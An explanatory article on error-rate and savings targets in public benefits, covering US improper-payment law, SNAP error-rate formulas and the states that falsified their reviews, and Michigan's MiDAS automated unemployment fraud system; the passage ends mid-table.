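# Error-rate and savings targets in public benefits, and the automated systems built to meet them

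## How benefit errors are counted and who sets the targets

Public benefits are payments that governments make to people who meet legal conditions: unemployment insurance, food assistance, child benefits, tax credits for low earners. Agencies decide claims based on a person's income, work and household, often from incomplete records, and an agency that decides millions of claims will get some wrong. Governments estimate how often this happens and what it costs. Many also set targets for their agencies, such as a ceiling on mistaken payments or a sum to recover, and agencies have turned to software to meet them. In Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia, agencies partly relying on this software accused large numbers of people of fraud they had not committed or pursued them for debts they did not owe.

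Nearly every case involves the same five parties. A funder, usually a national legislature or finance ministry, supplies the money and sets the target. An agency decides the claims and pays them. In the United States this is often a state agency spending mostly federal money, so it does not bear most of the cost of its mistakes. An auditor re-examines some of the agency's decisions and reports to the funder. A vendor builds or runs the agency's software under contract. The claimant applies for the benefit and is usually the only party sure to notice a wrongful denial, which means refusing or ending a benefit for someone entitled to it.

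### The ways a decision can go wrong

An agency can pay a claimant too much (an overpayment) or too little (an underpayment), wrongly deny a claim, or accuse an honest claimant of fraud, often adding a penalty to the demand for repayment. An auditor can detect overpayments and underpayments by recomputing a sample of payments, but this method misses wrongful denials because they produce no payment to sample.

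US unemployment insurance measures payment errors and wrongful denials separately. The Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information* bases its error estimate on a sample of payments made. Auditors draw a separate sample of refused claims under a programme called Denied Claims Accuracy, and the wrongful denials they find are not included in the payment error figure. The Department reports those denials by the reason given for refusal: "monetary" (earning too little), "separation" (how the job ended) and "nonseparation" (everything else, such as not being available for work). *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from the workers' rights organisation NELP, uses the sample of refused claims to look for states that turn away eligible people.

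The payment error rate of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is the share of benefit money that states pay in the wrong amount. Federal and state reviewers estimate it by re-examining a random selection of cases, called a quality control sample. The rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to the US Department of Agriculture, which runs the programme (USDA, 2026). This figure adds overpayments and underpayments together, so paying one household $100 too much and another $100 too little counts as $200 of error.

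Denials, terminations and suspensions go into a separate SNAP measure, the case and procedural error rate. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service put it at 44.5% for fiscal 2023, up from 23% in 2016. The rate covers more than wrongful denials, because reviewers also count an error if the state followed the wrong procedure, acted late or sent an unclear notice, even if the household did not qualify. In fiscal 2024, state rates ranged from 18.4% in Idaho to 82.3% in Georgia, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* tables. When states begin to pay part of SNAP benefits in October 2027, their share will depend on the payment error rate, not the case and procedural error rate.

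When USDA (2025) announced the fiscal 2024 rate, it described the figure as "not a measure of program fraud". The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also distinguishes payment errors from fraud across the federal government. Fairweather (2021), in *Transmittal of Appendix C to OMB Circular A-123*, gives the example of an applicant who misunderstands a form and enters individual income where it asks for household income. The resulting overpayment is an honest mistake, but it would be fraud if the applicant had understated the income on purpose, and the payment record could look the same in both cases. Agencies may therefore classify an overpayment as fraud only after adjudication, and they need not design their error samples to measure fraud. None of these US measures counts false accusations separately, so one appears, if at all, only as the denial that followed it.

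According to the Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025), unclear forms and instructions contribute to overpayments, underpayments and wrongful denials, so clearer ones help reduce all three. Requiring more documents from every applicant may stop some overpayments while turning away eligible people who cannot produce them. An error rate based only on payments leaves out these wrongful denials, so an agency gets the same credit for either change.

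### The US improper-payment laws

Federal law defines an "improper payment" as one that should not have been made or was made in the wrong amount, including underpayments. Most are mistakes, not fraud. In 2002, Congress began requiring agencies to estimate them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments Legislation*, many programmes then lowered their rates, but the government-wide total and rate both rose between fiscal 2004 and 2008.

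Congress responded with the *Improper Payments Elimination and Recovery Act of 2010* (2010), under which an agency complies only if it reports an improper payment rate below 10% for every programme that has an estimate. A 2012 law added annual targets for "high-priority" programmes and told OMB to set targets for recovering money. The *Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019* (2020) combined these rules in one statute. It kept the 10% ceiling but dropped the 2010 law's requirement that agencies be meeting their own reduction targets. Agencies now have to show improvement and have a plan to meet those targets.

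At least once every three years, agencies assess each programme that spends more than $10 million. If improper and undocumented payments together may exceed $100 million, or both $10 million and 1.5% of spending, the agency must each year produce a statistical estimate, explain the causes and publish a reduction target that OMB has approved. It must also describe how it holds managers, and where appropriate state governments, to that target through annual performance appraisals. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, then rules on whether the agency has complied.

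An agency whose error rate exceeds the limit must send Congress a plan with milestones and a named senior official accountable for progress. After two consecutive years over the limit, it must send OMB further proposals, and OMB may direct it to spend more on compliance. After three years, it must propose changes to the law or explain how it will comply without them. From the fourth year, it must report on everything it has tried. Congress set no fine at any of these stages, so the pressure comes from public exposure and any effect of performance appraisals on managers' careers.

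Many programmes still exceed the ceiling. GAO's *Improper Payments*, an April 2026 review by Congress's audit office, lists 19 with rates of at least 10% for fiscal 2025. They include the Earned Income Tax Credit for low earners (32.7%), unemployment insurance (14.9%) and SNAP (10.9%, which matches the rate USDA had published for the year before). The Department of Labor has set a goal of 9.9% for unemployment insurance in fiscal 2026, which it calls "aggressive" but which seems chosen to fall just below the ceiling.

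Of the $186 billion in improper payments that agencies reported for fiscal 2025, GAO found that 82% was overpayments and 5% was underpayments. Another 8% was "unknown", meaning that the agency lacked the documents to tell whether the payment was right. Agencies must by law count such payments as improper. The last 5% was "technically improper", meaning that the right person received the right amount but the agency skipped a step required by law or regulation. About an eighth of the total may therefore have been paid in the correct amount.

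An error rate can also change a lot when only the counting method changes. GAO reports that the estimate for one group of federal rental assistance programmes rose by 26.1 percentage points in fiscal 2025 because the housing department revised its method. GAO's June follow-up, *Improper Payments* (2026), describes a sharper change in the Department of Education's estimates for its Title I school grants. The department reported error rates of 14.8% in fiscal 2021 and 35.7% in 2022, which officials attributed almost entirely to unknown payments, and then 0% in 2023. It credited its own corrective measures for the drop, but its inspector general judged the 2023 estimate unreliable because of problems with sampling and estimation. This finding does not show that the department intended to produce an unreliable estimate.

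The system's designers recognised that controls have drawbacks. Under the 2019 act, agencies report whether they have the means to reduce improper payments to the point where further effort would cost more than it saved. That calculation includes only government money, not the weeks of benefit a claimant loses. Fairweather goes further and tells agencies to set a "tolerable rate", considering how far more controls "would undercut the program's mission". Yet the 10% limit applies to every programme, whatever rate its managers think tolerable and however hard its rules are to apply. The Department of Labor notes that states with stringent or complex unemployment rules tend to have higher error rates than states with simple ones.

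The *ZOMBIE Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April and now before the House, would narrow the count by limiting the main estimates to payments above the correct amount that cost the government money. It would exclude technical failures, which makes obvious sense, but it would also exclude underpayments, the only part of the figure that records harm to claimants.

### Ceilings, savings and quotas

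The 10% line is an error-rate ceiling, which limits the share of money that an agency may pay wrongly. Two other kinds of external target work differently, though people often treat all three as the same.

A savings target is the amount of money that a budget assumes a measure will recover or keep from being paid out. Once a finance ministry has included that amount in its forecasts, someone has to make up any shortfall, whether or not that much error ever existed. Where a ceiling applies to an error rate that includes underpayments, as in SNAP, correcting an underpayment improves the agency's score, but under a savings target the same correction costs the agency money.

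A fraud quota, or its softer form, an expected yield, sets how much fraud an agency should find, so the agency succeeds by making findings against people. Honest claimants and clear forms can keep an agency under an error ceiling, but they would leave it short of a fraud quota.

Several of the most famous cases involve savings targets or expected yields rather than ceilings on payment error rates, so they don't prove what such a ceiling does. Australia's Robodebt was a budget savings measure. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the French family benefits system, the pressure came largely from expectations about how much fraud would be detected and how much money recovered.

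US law also includes savings targets. Under the 2019 act, OMB sets targets for recovering improper payments, and agencies must run their recovery audits, which are searches for past overpayments, in a way that brings the government "the greatest financial benefit". For some types of spending, an agency may use up to a quarter of what it collects to improve its own financial management. As a safeguard, a private contractor may look for overpayments and write to the people concerned, but may not make the final decision that an overpayment occurred.

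### Rules, risk scores and language models

Agencies under any of these targets need a way to pick out suspect cases, and the systems they use fall into three broad types.

With fixed rules, officials decide in advance what will flag a claimant, such as declared wages that differ from the employer's records by more than a set amount. Anyone who can see the rule can check it against the law, and the same facts always give the same answer. But a mistake in the rule affects everyone the rule applies to. The Michigan and Australian systems relied mainly on fixed rules.

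A machine-learning model is trained on past cases in which investigators did or did not find a problem. It gives each new case a risk score, an estimate of how likely the case is to contain an error or fraud, and officials open the files with the highest scores. Flaws in the records of past cases carry over into the scores. If investigators mostly looked at one group of claimants, the model learns mostly from what they found in that group. If the records don't separate honest mistakes from fraud, the scores won't either. The Dutch and French agencies used scores of this kind.

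Language models are the newest of these automated systems. Unlike rules and scores, they can read payslips, letters and caseworkers' notes, compare them and draft a finding. They can also misread a document or include something that is not in the file, and a hurried caseworker may accept the error because the prose is fluent.

For the claimant, the type of system often matters less than what happens after it flags a case. A flag may prompt a person to review the file, or it may trigger a letter demanding money.

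Take 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. A detector catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. There are 1,000 fraudulent claims, and it catches 900. There are 99,000 honest ones, and it flags 4,950. In all it flags 5,850 people, of whom 900, or about 15%, committed fraud. The other 85% are false positives, correct cases that the system marks as fraud. In general, if p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, s the share of fraud that the detector catches and f the share of honest claims that it flags, the chance that a flagged person committed fraud is

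ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The result depends heavily on p, the base rate. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, about two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct. At 1%, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of honest claims to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct.

A list on which 15% of people committed fraud may be quite useful as a first filter for human investigators, since a random list would contain 1%. But treating everyone on it as guilty would be disastrous, because 85% of them did not commit fraud. Suppose that the funder expects the agency to find 2,000 frauds among these claims, when only 1,000 exist. An agency that investigates every flag properly will find fewer than half that number. If it counts every flag as fraud instead, it will report almost three times the quota.

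Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The measure is a proxy for the goal, and people under pressure to improve the measure will find ways to do so that don't help the goal or even damage it.

An error-rate ceiling has the same problem as a quota. If the agency in the example refused all 5,850 flagged claims, it would pay the remaining 94,150, of which 100 would be fraudulent. Fraud among paid claims would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. An auditor who sampled payments would record a large improvement, but the sample would not include the 4,950 honest people who lost their benefits.

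## The US food assistance error rate and the states that falsified it

State agencies decide who gets SNAP benefits and how much, but the federal government pays for all the benefits until October 2027, when states take on a share of the cost. USDA judges the agencies largely by their payment error rates, and for more than a decade it paid bonuses to the states with the best rates. From about 2008, officials in several states lowered their reported rates without making payments more accurate. They did this with a consultant's advice and their own review staff, without AI, so the episode is a baseline for how people respond to an error-rate target, which some states now use AI tools to meet.

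### From a sample of households to a rate

Each state agency draws a random sample of its SNAP households through the year. For each sampled household, a reviewer checks who lived there, what they earned and which expenses they could deduct, then recalculates the benefit. The reviewer is not the caseworker who made the original decision, but both work for the state. Together the states review about 50,000 cases a year, and USDA staff review about half of these again, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. When reviewers find a mistake, the state must recover the overpayment or make up the underpayment.

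The error in each case is the gap between what the state paid and what it should have paid, whichever way the mistake went. Small gaps don't count. In fiscal 2026, reviewers ignore a gap of $58 a month or less if the household was eligible, but a gap of $59 counts in full. A household that was not eligible at all gets no such tolerance, and its whole benefit is an error. The state's rate is the sum of the errors divided by the sum of the benefits. Kevin Corinth, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sets out the formula and its incentives (Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*):

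R = Σ f(Bᵢ) / Σ Bᵢ

Here Bᵢ is the benefit that household i received, Bᵢ* is the correct benefit, and f(Bᵢ) is the error that counts. f(Bᵢ) equals |Bᵢ − Bᵢ*| if that gap is over $58 or the household was ineligible, and 0 otherwise.

USDA lists the tolerance as $5 until 1999, $25 for most of the following decade, $50 in 2012 and 2013, and $37 in 2014. Since then it has followed the cost of a standard basket of food. A $40 error would have counted in 2011 and 2014, but not in 2012 or 2013. USDA itself made the 2012 increase. In a September 2015 audit, the USDA Office of Inspector General listed that increase among the policies that had helped lower the national error rate to a record low of 3.2% in fiscal 2013.

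USDA uses its own reviews to correct the state's figure. The method is in the federal regulations, under the eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, and for overpayments it is:

y′ = y + b(X − x)

X is the average overpayment that state reviewers found in their full sample. In the smaller set of cases that USDA also reviewed, x is the state's average and y is USDA's. The slope b, from a regression of the federal findings on the state's, measures how much USDA's figure tends to rise when the state's rises by a dollar. If the state finds an average overpayment of $20 in its full sample and $19 in the smaller set, USDA finds $24 in that smaller set, and b is 0.9, the corrected average is 24 + 0.9 × (20 − 19), or $24.90. With an average benefit of $300, the correction raises the state's overpayment rate from 6.7% to 8.3%. USDA makes the same correction for underpayments and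 adds the two rates together.

This correction changes a state's figure only when federal reviewers disagree with the state. If they agree in every case, y equals x, b equals 1 and the formula gives X, the state's own figure. A state that keeps an error out of the file USDA sees can therefore keep it out of the rate. USDA also raises a state's error rates when it completes less than 98% of its required sample, but the increase is small. At 90% completion, the overpayment and underpayment rates each rise by only a fifth of a standard error (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty).

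### What lowers the rate

Corinth shows that whether the error-rate formula rewards a state for turning a household away depends on the household. Some commentators have taken the formula to reward denials in general, because it does not count wrongful ones. If a state's counted errors add up to E and its benefits to T, its rate is E/T. Enrolling a household with benefit B and counted error f changes the rate to (E + f)/(T + B). This lowers the rate exactly when f/B is less than E/T, so a household lowers the rate if its expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. Families with large benefits and simple, well-documented circumstances lower the rate, and a state that refuses them ends up with a higher one. Households whose circumstances are hard to verify can raise the rate, even if they are eligible.

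An underpayment also raises the error rate more than an overpayment of the same size. Both add the same amount to the top of the fraction, but an overpayment increases the total benefits at the bottom while an underpayment reduces them. Corinth gives the example of a state with a single household due $300. If the state pays $400, its error rate is 100/400, or 25%. If it pays $200, the rate is 100/200, or 50%. The difference is much smaller when the household is one of a million. In that case, a $100 underpayment raises the rate as much as an overpayment of about $100 × (1 + R)/(1 − R), where R is the state's error rate. That is $111 at an error rate of 5%, $122 at 10% and $135 at 15%.

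Overpayments of $58 or less lower the error rate because they increase the total benefits in the denominator without adding to the errors in the numerator. The payment that lowers the rate most is the correct benefit plus $58.

The table compares these tactics with honest work in a hypothetical state that has 100 eligible households, each due $300 a month. The state pays 80 of them correctly. The other 20 are hard to verify, and it overpays ten of them by $120 and underpays the other ten by $120. The table gives the state's error rate at the start and after each of four changes. Where the state corrects or denies hard cases, half of those cases are overpayments and half are underpayments.

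| What the state does | Errors counted | Benefits paid | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | $2,400 | $30,000 | 8.0% |
| Pays six hard cases correctly | $1,680 | $30,000 | 5.6% |
| Denies six hard cases | $1,680 | $28,200 | 5.96% |
| Denies six easy cases | $2,400 | $28,200 | 8.5% |
| Overpays all 80 easy cases by $58 | $2,400 | $34,640 | 6.9% |

Denying the six hard cases lowers the state's error rate 85% as much as paying them correctly would, and it usually takes less work. It also gets the state below 6%, where it would owe no cost share. The six households together lose $1,800 a month. In the last row, the state overpays by $4,640, nearly twice the total of the errors that count, and its rate falls by more than a percentage point.

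All 20 hard cases in this example contain an error, but a real agency knows only that some households are riskier than others. A household might be due $300, with any mistake equally likely to overpay or underpay it by $120. In a state with an 8% error rate, enrolling that household raises the expected rate if the chance of a mistake is above 20%. The agency can therefore improve its expected rate by refusing households it would have paid correctly almost 80% of the time. At a 6% error rate, the cut-off falls to 15%, so the agency has more reason to refuse risky households as its record improves.

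A state can exploit this only to a limited extent. Corinth points out that setting benefits wrong on purpose is illegal, so no agency could openly add $58 to every payment. But caseworkers often have to settle doubtful cases, and the formula favours settling them a little high. Corinth says Congress may not have known of this asymmetry, since the formula is older than the cost share, and suggests dividing by the benefits that households should have received.

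### The separate count of denials

The case and procedural error rate, USDA's separate measure for denials, includes errors other than wrongful denials. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that in fiscal 2023, when the national rate was 44.5%, reviewers judged 17% of decisions to be inaccurate. They also judged 18% of notices inaccurate and 15% unclear, and found that agencies had acted late in 13% of cases. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, concludes that the 14 states with rates above 50% in fiscal 2024 wrongly refused or cut off more than half of the eligible people they dealt with, but the federal breakdown doesn't support this.

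Still, 17% is about one wrong decision in six, and the figure excludes some people who miss out on benefits. FRAC gives the example of an applicant who cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview. The state records a missed interview, and reviewers count the denial as proper.

South Dakota had the lowest state rate in fiscal 2024, at 7.07%, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. A state with a rate above the national average must write a plan to lower it, but the federal penalties apply only to payment errors.

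### Bonuses, penalties and competition between states

USDA once paid states to do well on both measures. The eCFR's *High performance bonuses* provided $48 million a year. Half went to ten states for payment accuracy: the seven with the lowest payment error rates and the three whose rates had fallen most. Another $6 million went to states for accurate denials, $12 million to those that reached a large or growing share of their poorer residents, and $6 million to those that processed applications on time. State agencies had to spend the money on running SNAP.

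A state that lowered its payment error rate by denying eligible people therefore put its other bonuses at risk. Falsifying the reviews avoided that risk because it changed the payment error rate without affecting the figures for denials and access.

The penalties were smaller and rarer. Between 2004 and the 2015 audit, USDA awarded more than $220 million in bonuses and imposed less than $27 million in penalties. A state owes a penalty if USDA is 95% confident that the state's error rate has exceeded 105% of the national average for at least two consecutive years. The penalty is 10% of the state's benefits multiplied by the difference between its error rate and 6%. Arizona paid out $2.0 billion in benefits in fiscal 2025 with an error rate of 10.8%, so the formula would give a penalty of a little under $10 million. Corinth calculates that a 15% cost share would come to $293 million.

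States competed with each other for most of this money, and the penalty also depended on the national average error rate. When some states reported lower rates, the average fell, and a state whose own rate had not changed could end up above the penalty threshold. Officials in two states told the inspector general's auditors that they had to hire a consultant to keep up with states that already had one. One state's SNAP director called bias in the reviews "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

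### Finding cases correct

The main consultant in the affair was Julie Osnes, who ran a small firm in Pierre, South Dakota. She advised various states on their reviews between 2008 and 2013, according to *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Washington, 2019). USDA reimbursed half of what states spent on administering SNAP, including consultants' fees, so it paid half the cost of advice on lowering the error rates it used to judge them. The Northside Sun, a local newspaper, reported that Mississippi alone paid Osnes $463,000.

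Virginia hired Osnes in 2010. According to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million* (2017), the state agency admitted training its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a benefit decision correct. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample.

Dropping a case from the quality control sample has the same effect on the reported error rate as denying the household. If the 100 households in the example above were the sample, removing six of the hard cases would leave $1,680 of errors in $28,200 of benefits, and the state would again report 5.96%. The six households would keep receiving benefits, but in the wrong amount.

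The Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* (2017) describes in more detail the methods Wisconsin admitted using. Reviewers created grounds for dropping cases by discouraging households from answering questions or by pursuing information they did not need. They asked leading questions to elicit answers that would remove errors, and they applied policies selectively. They also left verifying information out of the documents they gave USDA and contested every difference federal reviewers found. These last two practices defeat the statistical correction, which depends on USDA having the same information as the state.

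The inspector general's auditors found similar methods in other states. They visited eight states. Seven had hired consultants, as had some counties in the eighth, California. The audit does not name the consultants, but one had worked in five of the eight states and recommended that reviewers "should be commended for each review finding that confirms a correct case". The advice was mostly about the reviewers, with little on how caseworkers could make fewer mistakes.

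One technique was income averaging, or spreading income reported for a long period evenly over shorter ones. A reviewer who had found an overpayment would ask for more payslips than usual, hoping that lower pay in earlier months would bring the average down. In one case this reduced the error from $91 to $74. Another technique was to look for expenses the household had never reported, because a new deduction raises the benefit it was due and so shrinks the overpayment. After a reviewer found that one household had received $164 too much, the consultant suggested averaging its child support over a longer period than normal and asking about childcare costs, and the error fell to $84. Federal policy forbids reviewers from seeking unreported information to offset an error.

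Some of these corrections may have been right. A household with unreported childcare costs might have been due more. But rechecking only the cases marked as errors biases the rate even if every correction is right. Suppose 100 cases in a sample contain errors, and the reviewers catch 90 of them but wrongly mark ten correct cases as errors. They report 100 errors, which is the right number because their mistakes cancel out. If they then recheck only those 100 cases and clear the ten that were correct, they report only 90, because they haven't looked for the ten errors they missed.

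Error review committees did much of this rechecking. USDA allowed states to use the committees to study errors and plan improvements, but seven of the eight states used them, or something similar, to reduce or remove errors before reporting to USDA.

Staff in three of the audited states objected to the consultants' practices. In Virginia, reviewers told their supervisors that the methods lacked integrity and broke USDA's rules. The state admitted that its quality control manager had pressured and intimidated them into using the methods. The reviewers said the pressure included threats of dismissal, bad performance reviews and the loss of permission to work from home.

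### How far the reported rates fell

The auditors compared each state's error rate before and after it hired a consultant.

| State | Year of hiring | Rate before | Rate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 2004 | 8.77% | 4.94% | 44% |
| Nebraska | 2005 | 5.60% | 4.45% | 21% |
| Florida | 2007 | 8.59% | 4.15% | 52% |
| Wisconsin | 2009 | 7.38% | 1.11% | 85% |
| Texas | 2010 | 6.90% | 2.13% | 69% |
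| Maryland | 2012 | 6.06% | 3.40% | 44% |
| Vermont | 2014 | 9.66% | 2.58% | 73% |

Vermont's second figure came from the state and had not yet gone through federal review. The average fall was 55%, or 52% after the auditors adjusted for the national trend. Four of the seven states soon won bonuses totaling more than $15 million.

The Food and Nutrition Service objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The auditors answered that they had found no evidence that training, better computer systems or wider data matching explained such sudden drops. The comparison is still weak, because states tend to look for help after a bad year, and some would have improved the next year anyway. Adjusting for the national trend doesn't correct for this.

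Two states' own records are better evidence because they give the error rate with and without the tactics. In one state, reviewers who followed the consultant's advice cut the reported rate from 3.86% to 3.45%. An error review committee also cut a state's rate from 3.45% to 2.91% after clearing errors from 16 of the 53 cases it reviewed. The matching 3.45% figures suggest that this was the same state, in which case the tactics together reduced its rate by about a quarter. In the other state, the committee lowered the rate from 2.23% to 1.89%, a fall of 15%. These reductions are large but well short of 55%. The records were incomplete, so the tactics may have had a larger effect than the auditors could document, or other factors may have contributed.

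### The settlements and the missing national rates

The audit led to a federal investigation under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid out based on false information. In April 2017, Virginia agreed to pay $7.15 million over bonuses it had wrongly received for 2011 to 2013. Wisconsin then agreed to pay $6.99 million over its bonuses for 2009 to 2011. Osnes and her firm paid $751,571.

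The two largest settlements came later. Texas paid $15.3 million over bonuses for 2010, 2013 and 2014 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Washington, *Texas Health and Human Services Commission Agrees to Pay Over $15 Million*, 2019). Florida paid $17.5 million and gave up another $14.7 million in bonuses it had won but not yet received (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Washington, *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*, 2021). The Florida announcement does not name Osnes as the state's adviser. Louisiana, Alaska, Mississippi and Tennessee also settled. By August 2021 the government had recovered over $67 million from the eight states and Osnes (Department of Justice, *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million*).

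The evidence is strongest for Virginia and Wisconsin, because both admitted what they had done. Osnes, Texas, Florida and Tennessee settled allegations without being found liable.

USDA had started its own review in 2014, before the audit came out, and found problems with the data from 42 of the 53 state and territorial SNAP agencies. It published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. For 2015 it released rates for only the 11 agencies whose figures it could validate, and paid bonuses to ten of them, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. The penalty formula compares each state's error rate with the national average, so it had no benchmark for those two years.

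USDA publicly called this a problem of "data quality", but internal documents obtained by the farm-policy news service Agri-Pulse referred to "biased practices" in the 42 agencies (Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*). This doesn't mean that all 42 deliberately falsified their figures. A reviewer can introduce bias by following a bad local habit, and the government reached settlements with only eight of them.

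When USDA resumed publishing the error rate, it reported 6.3% for fiscal 2017, up from 3.66% for 2014. USDA (2018) attributed the increase largely to better measurement rather than a real rise in wrong payments. The tolerance barely changed, from $37 in 2014 to $38 in 2017, so it can't explain the increase. If the true rate was about the same in both years, the 2014 figure left out about 40% of the errors.

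State officials were probably not responsible for all of that. The auditors concluded that USDA's handbook for reviewers broke federal regulations in ways that hid errors. It let reviewers accept a household's unsupported word on 24 of the 48 items they had to check. For 43 of the 48, they could assume in some circumstances that nothing had changed since the household last reported. Reviewers also calculated the error in two ways and, if both results were above the tolerance, reported the smaller one. The Food and Nutrition Service disputed the auditors' reading of the regulations on this last point, but it revised the handbook during the years without a national rate. The increase to 6.3% therefore reflects both stricter federal instructions and the end of the states' tactics, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

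### What Congress changed

Congress abolished the bonuses in the 2018 farm bill, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *2018 Farm Bill*. States could no longer win bonuses by falsifying their payment error rates, but they also lost the $24 million a year for accurate denials, access and speed. The penalties for payment errors stayed. FRAC calls the result "a textbook case of bad incentives", and gives the extreme example of a state that denies every application and so has no payment errors.

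States also still review their own work. In 1987 a National Academy panel recommended that federal staff do all the reviews, because a state employee who reports an error may cost the state money. USDA then commissioned a study from the Urban Institute, a research organisation, which found no strong evidence that this would change the error rates and estimated that it would cost the federal government 16% more. When the inspector general made the same recommendation in 2015, USDA cited that study. The auditors replied that it dated from 1989, before states had begun using consultants in this way. USDA agreed to reconsider the idea but kept the two-stage system. Under current federal regulations, USDA must evaluate at least two states' quality control systems a year where practicable. At that minimum pace, evaluating all 53 agencies would take more than 26 years.

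## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system, 2013–2015

Unemployment insurance pays a weekly benefit to people who have lost their jobs. US states run it under federal rules and with federal money for administration. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find a claimant guilty of fraud, set the penalty and start collecting it without staff reading the file. The agency turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. By then it had accused between 40,000 and 50,000 people (its own counts differ), and it later withdrew most of the accusations.

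Michigan automated its decisions about unemployment fraud, whereas the officials who falsified SNAP error rates had tampered with reviews of past decisions. The automation was part of a much larger project called MiDAS, which replaced a 30-year-old mainframe and also handled employers' taxes and benefit payments, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017).

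### From a data mismatch to a fraud finding

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency and flagged discrepancies. The fullest account of what happened next is *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules known as logic trees, in which each answer leads to another question or to an outcome.

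Some of the discrepancies arose only from how the agency handled wages. Employers reported quarterly totals, but eligibility depends on weekly earnings. To estimate those, the agency used income averaging, as Australia's Robodebt scheme later did, so a person who worked in April and claimed benefits in June could appear to have done both at once. Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. In the court's March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the judge described averaged wages as "falsified evidence".

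After flagging a discrepancy, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online correspondence, or 14 if they used paper. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, but its logic trees required a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency if no answer came. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

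Unlike the agency's previous questionnaire, the new one did not include the facts behind the suspicion or a warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

Many claimants had also stopped receiving benefits long before the questionnaire arrived. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later because she had not answered. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading letters in the account because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency sent Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address in Flint where she said she no longer lived. Davison gave the agency a new address two months later, but it never sent the questionnaire again.

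Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of twice the overpayment if it was under $500, or four times the overpayment if it was $500 or more. Cahoo's overpayment of $7,095 therefore carried a penalty of $28,380. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, and if they did not pay, it requested their federal and state tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. It collected $5,983.71 in this way from Kristen Mendyk, though its letters to her kept coming back as undeliverable.

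Staff could do every step except generating the questionnaire, but they had to apply the same logic trees as the system, so an employee's name in the file did not mean anyone had weighed the evidence. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk. But the system's log marked them "batch", its label for automatic changes, and showed them passing through several stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

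Documents obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major failure in importing data into the $47 million system, which meant that it often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed (Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*).

### Who found the 93% error rate

Reviewers examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). At the time, the agency counted 53,633 fraud cases in all.

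Accounts differ on who carried out this review. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an appeals court ruling, credits the Michigan Auditor General with finding the high error rate. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* also credits the Auditor General with finding that almost all the accused were innocent.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its own cases. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that the agency announced the result in December 2016. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the 2016 review of more than 20,000 computer-decided cases as the first part of a larger review by the agency. According to Michigan Building Trades, the US Department of Labor also took part.

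The Auditor General had published a different figure in February 2016. Only 8% of the computer-made fraud findings that claimants appealed were upheld, while 64% were reversed or dismissed, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. These results don't show how often the findings were wrong overall, because people with a strong defence are more likely to appeal. The two figures are easy to confuse because 8% upheld sounds like a 92% error rate. Judges also sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

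### The cases that staff had handled

In January 2017, under pressure from US Representative Sander Levin, the agency extended its review to cases that the computer had flagged and staff had then worked on. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency also reassigned its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that month. The agency published the final results in August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017).

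| Review | Findings reviewed | Share overturned |
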